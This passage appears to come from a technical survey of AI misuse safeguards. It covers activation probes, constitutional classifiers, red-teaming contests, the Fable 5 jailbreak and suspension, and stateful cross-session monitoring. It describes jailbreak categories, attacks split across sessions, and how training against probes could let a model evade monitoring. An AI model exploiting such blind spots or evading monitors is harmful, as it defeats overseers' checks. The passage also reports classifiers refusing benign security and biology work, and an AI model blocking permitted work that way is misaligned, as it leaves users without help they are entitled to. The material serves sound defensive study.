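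Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, using about a quarter of their training data. Using more didn't help. They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose work they had kept out of training, at a threshold that blocked 0.1% of ordinary conversations. When the probe read all the layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Reading fewer layers was consistently worse. Smoothing and the weighted loss each helped on their own, and using both worked best. The probe did better than the smaller of two separate text classifiers and almost as well as the larger one, which they had built from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

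The 1.4% is probably too low for an attacker who knows about the probe, because the attacks were static. Cunningham and colleagues also counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point, even after some harmful text had appeared, and cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens.

### The Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes on much longer inputs. They wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. As with removing knowledge, the subject is difficult because attackers and defenders have so much in common, and here both also sound like ordinary programmers.

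The probes read one layer in the middle of the model. The training data contained only short prompts and conversations, while the long test inputs were close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. For each design, Kramár and colleagues trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. They compared the probes with Gemini models prompted to judge the same requests.

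The table gives the share of attacks missed and the share of long harmless inputs flagged. The disguised attacks are harmful requests that another model rewrote during automated red-teaming. The selected probe uses attention with rolling means. AlphaEvolve is a Google system that searched automatically for better designs.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Weighted error |
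|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged linear probe | 99.13% | 70.48% | 47.56% | 63.32% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 2.40% | 43.39% | 35.91% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, trained on long inputs | 1.34% | 3.33% | 35.50% | 29.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 5.17% | 44.78% | 30.50% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Selected probe | 3.03% | 2.41% | 42.46% | 26.25% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
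| AlphaEvolve's probe | 4.76% | 11.28% | 27.61% | 32.05% | 1.72% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.06% | 8.74% | 20.65% | 13.51% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The averaged linear probe missed almost every long attack. It was also weak in general, partly because Kramár and colleagues had tuned their training for larger designs, but averaging seems to explain its failure on long inputs. A linear probe trained in the same way, but using the highest value of a moving average, missed only 1.73% of long attacks. But it flagged 13.55% of long harmless inputs and 75.41% of harmless conversations about security, so better pooling was not enough to make a linear probe usable.

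Training on long inputs fixed the attention probe, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The activations for a million tokens take up so much memory that the training system has to keep moving them in and out of the processors. A large company could afford this for one probe, but the cost is a bigger obstacle when searching for a good design, since AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs. The selected probe's weighted error was close to that of the attention probe trained on long inputs, even though its own training included none.

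### Why false positives count most

Kramár and colleagues combined the results on all their test sets into one weighted error. If e<sub>i</sub> is the error rate on test set i, then:

$$E = \frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weight w<sub>i</sub> is 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. One extra percentage point of false positives on a set of ordinary prompts therefore adds as much to the error as ten extra points of missed attacks. The same weights were used to choose each probe's threshold on the validation data.

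This is because attacks are rare. On short prompts, the selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests and missed 8.58% of attacks. If a service received a million such requests and 100 were attacks, the probe would catch about 91 attacks and flag about 7,000 harmless requests. False positives on harmless security questions count for less because Kramár and colleagues consider it acceptable to flag some of these questions.

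These weights make sense for choosing a detector to check all of a service's traffic, but they are less helpful for judging how well it withstands attackers. The selected probe's weighted error of 2.64% looks close to prompted Gemini's 2.04%, but the probe missed twice as many of the disguised attacks. Even those attacks were fairly weak, because the attacking model rewrote each request once and did not adapt to the probe. A more complicated attack that learned from feedback did not do significantly better. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Google has nevertheless deployed probes based on this work in Gemini, where they can catch less determined users with little extra computation.

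### Probes and text classifiers make different mistakes

The selected probe did worse than prompted Gemini on disguised and multi-turn attacks but better on known jailbreaks, where it missed 2.41% and Gemini missed 8.74%. A probe may therefore be useful even alongside a better text classifier, if it catches some attacks the classifier misses. Two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same attacks.

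Cunningham and colleagues ranked the exchanges in their recorded attacks by each detector's harmfulness score, then compared the rankings. The larger text classifier's ranking agreed less with the probe's than with the smaller text classifier's, although all three were trained on similar data. One likely reason is that the probe uses the guarded model's interpretation of the text, while a separate classifier has to form its own.

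To combine two detectors, Cunningham and colleagues took a weighted average of their logits:

$$z = \alpha z_1 + (1-\alpha)\, z_2$$

If the probe gives a logit of −1 and the classifier gives 3, their equally weighted average is 1, so the classifier can correct the probe's mistake. Combining the probe with the larger classifier gave the lowest attack success rate of any pair, well below that of either one alone. Combining the two text classifiers helped only modestly, although it took more compute. The researchers chose each pair's weights on the test data, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the larger classifier.

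A cascade runs the probe on every exchange and the larger classifier only on those the probe flags, which still gives much of this benefit. On the same recorded attacks, the cascade was more robust than the larger classifier alone and used a hundredth of the compute. Anthropic has since built a full system with a probe as its first stage.

The Gemini study used a slightly different rule, in which prompts with very low probe scores pass, prompts with very high scores are blocked, and the text model judges the rest. When the selected probe referred about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either detector alone. One setting did better than Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars were wide, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the saving is large even if the improvement is small.

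### Finding misuse in long agent sessions

An agent may work for hours on ordinary tasks before a user asks for something harmful. A useful monitor has to find the harmful part without interrupting the rest. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues presented a probe for this purpose, built for Beam, a large model from their company, Reflection AI.

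The main change was to the labels. A language model split each session into chunks, each with a single request, action or explanation, and labelled each chunk by answering a series of questions about the company's cyber policy. It left a chunk unlabelled if the answers didn't lead to a clear verdict. Training used just over a million labelled chunks from about 52,000 sessions.

Labeling each chunk of a session, rather than the session as a whole, shows the probe where the harm is. Alfano and colleagues trained otherwise identical probes on both kinds of label and measured detection at false positive rates up to 10%, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes trained on chunk labels were better at finding harmful requests, scoring 0.900 compared with 0.641 for probes trained on session labels. The session-label probes were slightly better at deciding whether a session contained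 any harm, scoring 0.958 compared with 0.947.

The probe also has a memory. It uses a minGRU, a small recurrent network that keeps a running state m and updates it at each token:

$$m_t = (1 - g_t)\, m_{t-1} + g_t\, c_t$$

Here c is new information from the current token, and g is a learned gate between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old state to replace. A moving average is similar, but its gate is fixed. If the state is 9 after a suspicious request, and the next three tokens are routine with c = 0, a moving average with g = 0.5 falls to about 1.1. A minGRU can learn to set g to 0.01 for routine tokens, which leaves the state at about 8.7. The actual state has 128 numbers, each with its own gate, and the whole probe has about 350,000 parameters.

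At a threshold that flagged at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test sessions. Kimi K3, a large general-purpose model prompted to read the text, detected 72.7%. Several details make this lead less impressive than it looks:

- The probe flagged 10.83% of harmless chunks and Kimi K3 flagged 7.21%. Most of the probe's false positives were in sessions that did contain harm, and many of the ones that the researchers inspected seemed to be harmful chunks with the wrong label.
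- For whole sessions, the gap was small. The probe caught 94.1% of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%.
- The probe had learned from labels made by the same process that graded the test, whereas Kimi K3 had only a prompt and one call per chunk.

The probe was also better at finding harm within a session across false positive rates up to 10%, so its lead isn't just due to a looser threshold. But on single requests about hacking techniques, Kimi K3 and two other text models detected more than the probe at low false positive rates. The probe also raised false alarms in 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, compared with 0.03% for Kimi K3, which judged each session as a whole.

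Alfano and colleagues then replayed attacks by an automated red-teaming agent that had adapted to Beam. They counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the answer. On this measure, the success rate fell from 8.27% of attempts to 0.56%. The results by goal are less reassuring. Of 88 harmful behaviours, 77 had at least one successful attack before monitoring, and 16 (18%) still had one that the probe missed, so an attacker with many attempts would still have succeeded on those goals. The agent had received no feedback from the probe, so its attacks were not attempts to evade it.

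The study also measured how much the probe slows a real service. With 64 people using Beam at once on four processors, running the probe on a fifth processor reduced the output rate by 0.6%. When the probe shared one of the four, the output rate fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. The probe's arithmetic may add almost no computation, but the service still has to move the activations to the probe and hold back each token until its score arrives.

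### Using probe scores in training

A developer with a good probe might want to use its scores to train the model, and not only to watch it. The simplest way would be to add the probe's estimate of harm to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{ordinary}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(w \cdot h + b)\right]$$

Training can lower the second term by making the model less harmful, or by changing the activations so that the probe no longer detects the harm. Suppose w is (1, 0), b is 0, and harmful text produces the activations (3, 2), which score 3. If training moves them to (−1, 2), the score falls to −1, but later layers may still be able to use the unchanged second activation to produce the same answer. Beam has 5,120 activations at each layer, and a linear probe reads only one direction among them, so information about the harm can remain in many others. The rerouting loss has a similar weakness.

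Nobody yet knows how often training would take this route. Alfano and colleagues want to investigate whether probe scores could be a useful training signal, but they say it is an open question whether probes are robust to models that evade monitoring, especially when the scores are used for optimisation. They cite work on monitors that read a model's chain of thought, which can become less reliable when training optimises against them. Their own tests covered only users who misuse the model. These users can change the prompt but cannot directly control the activations, whereas training changes the activations themselves.

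Using a probe only to track harmful behaviour during training is safer than training on its scores, because the model isn't rewarded for a low score. A developer that trains on the scores could keep a second probe out of training and check whether the two probes' scores still agree. This check would offer little protection if both probes were trained on the same examples, because they might detect nearly the same direction in the activations. Training a new probe afterwards would be a better test, since it could find harmful information that had moved to a different direction. The new probe would need fresh labels based on what the model wrote, because labels from the old probe would repeat its mistakes.

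## Classifiers that read the conversation

A separate classifier takes far more compute than a probe, but a developer can train it without access to the language model's activations and replace it without changing the language model. Unlike a prompt filter, it can also check the answer.

### From guard models to written rules

Guard models are language models fine-tuned to classify text as safe or unsafe. Meta released the best-known one, Llama Guard, in December 2023. The developer gives it a list of forbidden categories, such as violence or weapons, and a user's message or a model's answer. Llama Guard labels the text safe or unsafe and, if it is unsafe, names the category. Developers can edit the list without retraining, but a short list leaves many decisions to the guard model. For example, a category called "chemical weapons" doesn't specify whether someone may ask which household cleaners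 are dangerous to mix.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a system from Anthropic that replaces the list with a longer set of written rules, called a constitution. The rules for chemical weapons class purifying restricted chemicals as harmful, for example, and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless. Sharma and colleagues found that the harmless rules were essential for limiting false positives. They turn the rules into a classifier in four steps:

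1. A language model without refusal training writes requests that cover all the rules, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. A second model filters out any refusals.
3. Automatic rewriting varies the examples by translating them, rewording them and putting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model that has been given descriptions of known jailbreaks also writes new ones.
4. The developers fine-tune a language model on this data and on a pool of ordinary requests labelled harmless.

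The third step adds attacks to the training data, but it isn't adversarial training because the developers generate the attacks in advance instead of searching for the classifier's weaknesses as it learns. To cover a new subject or kind of attack, they edit the rules, generate new data and retrain the classifier. The guarded model keeps all its abilities because its weights don't change.

### An input classifier and an output classifier

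The 2025 system used two classifiers. The input classifier judged the whole prompt before the model answered. The output classifier judged the answer as the model wrote it, so that the system could stop partway. At every token, it estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. With y for the label of the full answer (1 if harmful, 0 if not) and p<sub>t</sub> for the estimate after t tokens, the training loss was:

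$$L = \lambda L_{\text{next token}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{BCE}(y,\, p_t)$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, as in the loss for probes. The first term keeps the classifier practised at predicting text, which helps against overfitting.

The estimate p<sub>t</sub> blended the current score s<sub>t</sub> with the highest score so far:

$$p_t = (1-\omega)\, s_t + \omega \max_{\tau \le t} s_\tau$$

If the scores for three successive tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, the highest score so far at each token is 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. This matches how the system works, since a score above the threshold ends the answer and a later low score can't restart it. But training on the maximum alone can be unstable, because the classifier learns only from the highest-scoring token. Sharma and colleagues therefore raised ω gradually from 0 to 1. When ω is 0.5, the third estimate in the example is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 =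 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues later found that their own weighted loss worked better, at least for probes.

### Over 3,000 hours of red-teaming

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype in which classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded that same model. They invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs paid searches for security flaws, and 183 actively participated. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, defined as one that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. The top prize was $15,000. From usage logs, the researchers estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" reflects the low end of that interval.

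None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When the answers had to match the unguarded model's level of detail, no report answered more than five. The attackers behind many of the best reports seemed to have exploited the automatic grader more than the classifiers, so these figures may overstate how much useful help the attackers got.

The prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The test therefore showed that classifiers could resist determined attackers, but not that they could do so at a tolerable false positive rate.

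The second version used smaller classifiers, built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and many more rules describing harmless content. It covered only chemical weapons. It lowered the success rate of automated jailbreaks, including techniques absent from the training data, from 86% to 4.4%. In 5,000 real conversations, it refused about 19 more (0.38 percentage points), an increase that Anthropic notes was not statistically significant. Refusals rose more noticeably on questions about chemistry. The classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

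The two best-known results therefore come from different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking a version that was too strict to use, while the paper reports only automated attacks on the usable version.

### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic then opened a guarded model to the public for a week. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four participants got the model to answer all eight, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and another had come close. The other two had obtained detailed answers to every question in ways that did not meet the contest's definition of universal. That distinction matters for measuring the classifiers, but all four participants obtained dangerous information.

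Participants in the contest had some advantages over a real attacker. They learned from an automatic grader whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker could find out only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it would normally update them in response to an attack.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison objected to the emphasis on universal jailbreaks, since one that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues justify it with a simple model of a project that takes many steps. The best participant in the first test had answered six questions in ten, so they assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting ten detailed answers in a row is then

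$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.6\%$$

This is a good argument if the attacker needs help with every step, but it assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. Only four red-teaming reports succeeded on the hardest question, while more than 30 succeeded on the easiest. An attacker who already understood the hard steps would need far less from the model. The other 40% of answers also contain partial information, which may be enough for someone with some training. Partial jailbreaks therefore matter most when the attacker is already competent.

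### Judging the prompt and the answer together

The meaning of an answer can depend on the prompt. "Four hours, at about half that temperature" might be advice about roasting lamb or about something harmful, and an output classifier that sees only the answer can't distinguish the two. An input classifier must judge the prompt before the answer shows how the model interpreted it.

Suppose a prompt P and an answer A are each usually harmless, but A is dangerous as a reply to P. An input classifier that passes P and an output classifier that passes A will let the dangerous pair through. Because neither classifier reads both P and A, adjusting their thresholds can stop the pair only by blocking every use of P or every use of A, which creates false positives.

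Cunningham and colleagues found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could exploit both blind spots. Such attacks can also make the model less capable. Two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, so many of the answers an attacker obtained would be wrong. But the gap between the two figures suggests that an attacker might find a version that reduces accuracy less.

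Their remedy was the exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and the answer together. It first judges the prompt alone, then judges the prompt with the answer so far after each batch of new tokens. It caches its work on the prompt so that it doesn't have to process the prompt again each time. The researchers found that their ordinary input classifier worked well on the prompt and answer together without special training.

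They compared it with the older design in another round of paid red-teaming, this time with eight questions. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Participants found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the older design and two in the new one, though they sent the new one only a third as many queries. Four of the 13 were universal jailbreaks, which got the model to answer all eight questions, and finding one took an average of 27 hours. The new design had one universal jailbreak, which took 100 hours to find. It needed 50% more compute for checking because it used a larger model to read the answers.

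### How a cascade reduces the compute

Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the compute with a cascade of two exchange classifiers, the first about a third the size of the second. The first checked everything and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second classifier on everything costs 1, the cascade costs

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

and the small classifier accounts for 77% of that, since it reads everything.

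The first stage can raise many false alarms because it only sends flagged exchanges to the second stage for another check. If it sends 100,000 out of a million exchanges and the second stage refuses 360 of them, the overall refusal rate is 0.036%. But the second stage can't catch an attack that the first stage misses. If the first stage catches 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those it receives, the cascade catches about 93%.

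The whole system needed 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. A newer second-stage classifier and better engineering accounted for a factor of three, so the cascade itself contributed a factor of about 1.8.

The final version replaced the first stage with a linear probe. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system then averaged their two logits, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. According to Anthropic, this system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

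### What one or two vulnerabilities can show

The table compares the four systems. Compute is relative to the older design, and the refusal rate is the share of real traffic that each system refused. The 95% intervals are calculated from the published counts.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | 95% interval | Relative compute | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
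| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues describe the last system as the most robust of the four, because it has the lowest rate. With so few events, chance could easily account for the ranking. If μ is the number of vulnerabilities one would expect on average, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of finding exactly k:

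$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}$$

The interval contains every value of μ that makes the observed count reasonably likely. For a count of one, the upper end is the value at which finding one or none has a probability of only 2.5%:

$$e^{-\mu}(1+\mu) = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mu \approx 5.57$$

The lower end is about 0.025, where the probability of finding one or more is 2.5%. Dividing both ends by 198,000 queries gives a range of 0.1 to 28.1 per million, which includes the measured rate of every other system in the table.

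If the last system were no better than the first, with 18.7 vulnerabilities per million queries, 198,000 queries would turn up about 3.7 on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. Pooling the three newer systems gives somewhat stronger evidence of improvement, with eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first. If the true rates were equal, a split at least this favourable to the newer systems would occur about 4.5% of the time. Reading both sides of the exchange therefore probably helps, but the figures aren't enough to rank the three newer systems.

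Even these calculations assume that vulnerabilities are found independently and that every query takes equal effort. One skilled person may find several related attacks, which makes the true uncertainty larger. The researchers also changed the contests for the two cascades, replacing four of the eight questions, raising the top prize to $35,000 and giving participants sample questions with marking schemes. These changes should have made the attackers more effective, so the rates may understate how well the cascades work.

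Participants found no universal jailbreak for the last system in about 1,736 hours. No attack in the contest got the two-stage cascade to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. But whether a contest turns up a universal jailbreak depends heavily on who enters. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the contest did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

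The evidence for the compute savings is much stronger, since it doesn't depend on a handful of events. The improvement in refusals is smaller than the 87% drop Anthropic reports. That figure compares the last system's 0.05% refusal rate with the original classifiers' 0.38-point increase in the sample of 5,000 conversations. In the table, the older design refused 0.073% of real traffic, so the drop is about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

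### Why most flags are wrong

A refusal rate of 0.05% sounds negligible, but real attacks on a chat service may be rarer still. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which ten are harmful. A classifier flags 500 of the million and catches nine of the ten harmful ones. The chance that a flagged exchange is really harmful is

$$\frac{9}{500} = 1.8\%$$

The other 491 flags are false positives. The classifier is still very accurate by the usual measures, since it catches 90% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags only 0.049% of harmless ones. In general, if b is the share of exchanges that are harmful, t the share of those that the classifier catches and f its false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is:

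$$\frac{tb}{tb + f(1-b)}$$

Even if the classifier caught all ten harmful exchanges, only 10 of 501 flags, or 2.0%, would be right. Reducing the false positives tenfold would help much more, since 9 of about 58 flags, or roughly 16%, would be right. These figures depend on how common attacks are. In a red-teaming contest, where nearly everyone is attacking, almost all of the same classifier's flags would be right.

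A developer's response to a flag therefore has to match the strength of the evidence. Refusing one answer is tolerable even if the flag is probably wrong. But if each flag in the example came from a different user, closing every flagged account would punish about 55 innocent people for each guilty one.

### Claude Fable 5

The Constitutional Classifiers compared above covered a narrow set of weapons. Anthropic applied the same approach to much broader subjects on 9 June 2026, when it released a new model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. The model came in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to a small group of vetted organisations. Claude Fable 5 was released to everyone, with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities.

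When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. This fallback makes false positives less harmful, because the user gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal. It also limits what an attacker can gain. In Anthropic's own tests of hacking skills, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, because the classifiers kept routing the tasks to Opus 4.8.

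Before the release, a bounty programme had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic said that it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and that it aimed to make them so slow and difficult that they could be caught before anyone used them widely.

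Three days later, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had obtained several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. According to CyberScoop, the administration reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too.

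Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that if recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak became the general rule, almost all new releases would halt. In later tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Security leaders made a similar point in a public letter. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) quotes one of them, Stamos, as saying that users could not give Fable the whole Linux kernel and tell it to find all the security bugs.

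The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an additional classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also caused more false positives during ordinary coding and debugging.

The two sides were partly judging different things. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* points out that the safeguards were supposed to block searches for vulnerabilities, so by that standard they had failed. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what an attacker gained from it, which was very little. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale that gives the lowest rating to any jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools, whichever safeguards it bypasses. This is a sensible way to rank known jailbreaks, although it suits Anthropic's side of the dispute. It is less useful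 for predicting the next one, since a narrow jailbreak found within days of release may mean that attackers could find worse ones.

### The safety margin

Anthropic attributes the disagreement over blocked requests to what it calls a safety margin. It deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through.

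Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100. Ordinary programming scores below 20, legitimate security work between 30 and 60, and dangerous requests above 70. A threshold of 65 separates the dangerous requests from the rest when nobody is attacking. But if a jailbreak can lower a request's score by 15, a dangerous request at 75 drops to 60 and gets through. With the threshold at 30, the jailbreak would have to lower the same request's score by more than 45, but the classifier would also block all of the legitimate security work.

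A margin also limits the harm from a minor jailbreak. In this example, an attack that lowers scores by 10 gets a request that scored 35 past the lower threshold, but that request was probably harmless. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every jailbreak reported by then, including Amazon's, had reached only material of this kind. Anthropic had made the margin much larger than in any earlier release.

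The table shows how Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block, until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a margin |
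| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, though the margin catches some by mistake |

The second row creates most of the difficulty. Security firms break into their clients' systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Their requests look the same as a criminal's, and even a better classifier couldn't check whether the client agreed by reading only the conversation.

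### Complaints and the reasons for caution

Security professionals began to complain on the day of the release. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM, said that Fable "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", including requests to read a blog post, according to *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Matt Suiche found that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the weaker model. He said the filter seemed to react to keywords, though he thought the caution understandable so early on, according to AIChief's *Security researchers raise alarms over Anthropic Fable's guardrails*. Both requests are benign by Anthropic's own definitions, so flagging them was an error even under its cautious policy. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) reports that other users had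 trouble with requests unrelated to security.

A small test from launch week gives some idea of the scale. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, which names no author, sent 120 multiple-choice questions to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a standard knowledge test. The classifiers blocked 43, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology. They blocked none on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

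Anthropic later explained that it had intentionally launched the model with almost all biology blocked, whereas the author treats the biology result as a misfire. The computer security result does not contradict the complaints, because textbook questions are much further from the boundary than the practical work professionals were trying to do. With only 15 questions, the true blocking rate could also be as high as 22%.

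Anthropic blocked requests so broadly mainly because a precise classifier takes weeks or months to develop, and the company preferred to release the model early for everyone whose work the blocking wouldn't affect. It also argued that one missed request could cause catastrophic harm in biology, where dangerous and beneficial research are hard to separate. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom, so a rule against studying toxins would have blocked that research.

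Later changes support the claim that much of the blocking was temporary, at least in biology. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announced about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks. The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted outside experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework now mostly get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and drug design still go to a weaker model.

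Cybersecurity has improved less. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which also covers the newer Fable 5.1 and 5.2, tells users to expect frequent fallbacks in security work. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger a fallback even if the user's request is innocent. Professionals with a legitimate defensive purpose can apply to have some limits lifted on the weaker Opus models. The application supplies information about the user that the conversation lacks, but approval doesn't give the user access to Fable's full abilities.

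## Monitoring across conversations and updating after an attack

A classifier that evaluates one conversation at a time can't distinguish a user's first jailbreak attempt from their three-hundredth. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after ten attempts and about 95% after 300. A provider that notices the failures and closes the account after the tenth therefore greatly reduces this risk without needing a more accurate classifier.

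The same classifier will also miss a harmful task divided into harmless-looking parts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) describe a case that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which attackers used its coding agent against thirty targets around the world. Each task looked innocent, and Anthropic identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

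### How a stateful monitor works

Stateful monitoring keeps a record of earlier requests and uses it to judge new ones. The monitor that Brown and colleagues built handles each request in four steps:

1. A language model scores the request and its conversation for suspiciousness, from 0 to 1.
2. A second model turns the whole text into one vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
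3. The system compares this vector with the average vector of each existing cluster of requests, from all users. The request joins the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. If the request looks suspicious, or its cluster has built up enough evidence from other sessions, another language model reads it alongside the most suspicious earlier requests in the cluster. That model decides whether to block it.

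With e for the new vector, c<sub>j</sub> for the average of cluster j and τ for the threshold, the third step is:

$$j^* = \arg\max_j \; e \cdot c_j, \qquad \text{join cluster } j^* \text{ if } e \cdot c_{j^*} \geq \tau$$

Suppose e is (0.8, 0.6), two clusters have averages of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and τ is 0.7. The dot products are 0.8 and 0.6, so the request joins the first cluster. The system measures the evidence in a cluster by adding up the cluster's highest suspicion scores. If the service blocks single requests only above 0.8, requests that score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 all get through. Their total of 1.5 would trigger a review if the cluster's threshold were 1.4.

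Clustering also keeps the delay short. If a service has sorted a million conversations into 2,000 clusters, each new request needs 2,000 comparisons instead of a million. Few requests reach the last step, and the monitor added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

### Warnings, bans and stored data

When a classifier flags a request, the provider can refuse it, warn the user, limit how quickly the user can send more, or close the account. Most single flags are wrong when attacks are rare, but repeated flags are stronger evidence. Suppose a million harmless users each send 200 requests a month, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of those requests. Each user then gets 0.1 flags a month on average. By the Poisson formula, about 95,000 users get at least one flag that month, but only about 155 get three or more. A provider could reasonably warn people after one flag and consider a ban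 only after several.

This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but often they won't be. A virologist may trigger the same false positive every working day, so a person should probably review the case before the provider closes the account.

An account also doesn't always correspond to one person. If 500 researchers at a university share an account, a monitor may combine their unrelated questions into what looks like a single dangerous project, and banning the account would cut all of them off. A monitor that checks each account separately may also miss a dangerous project that one person has split across five accounts, so Brown and colleagues group requests by meaning across all accounts.

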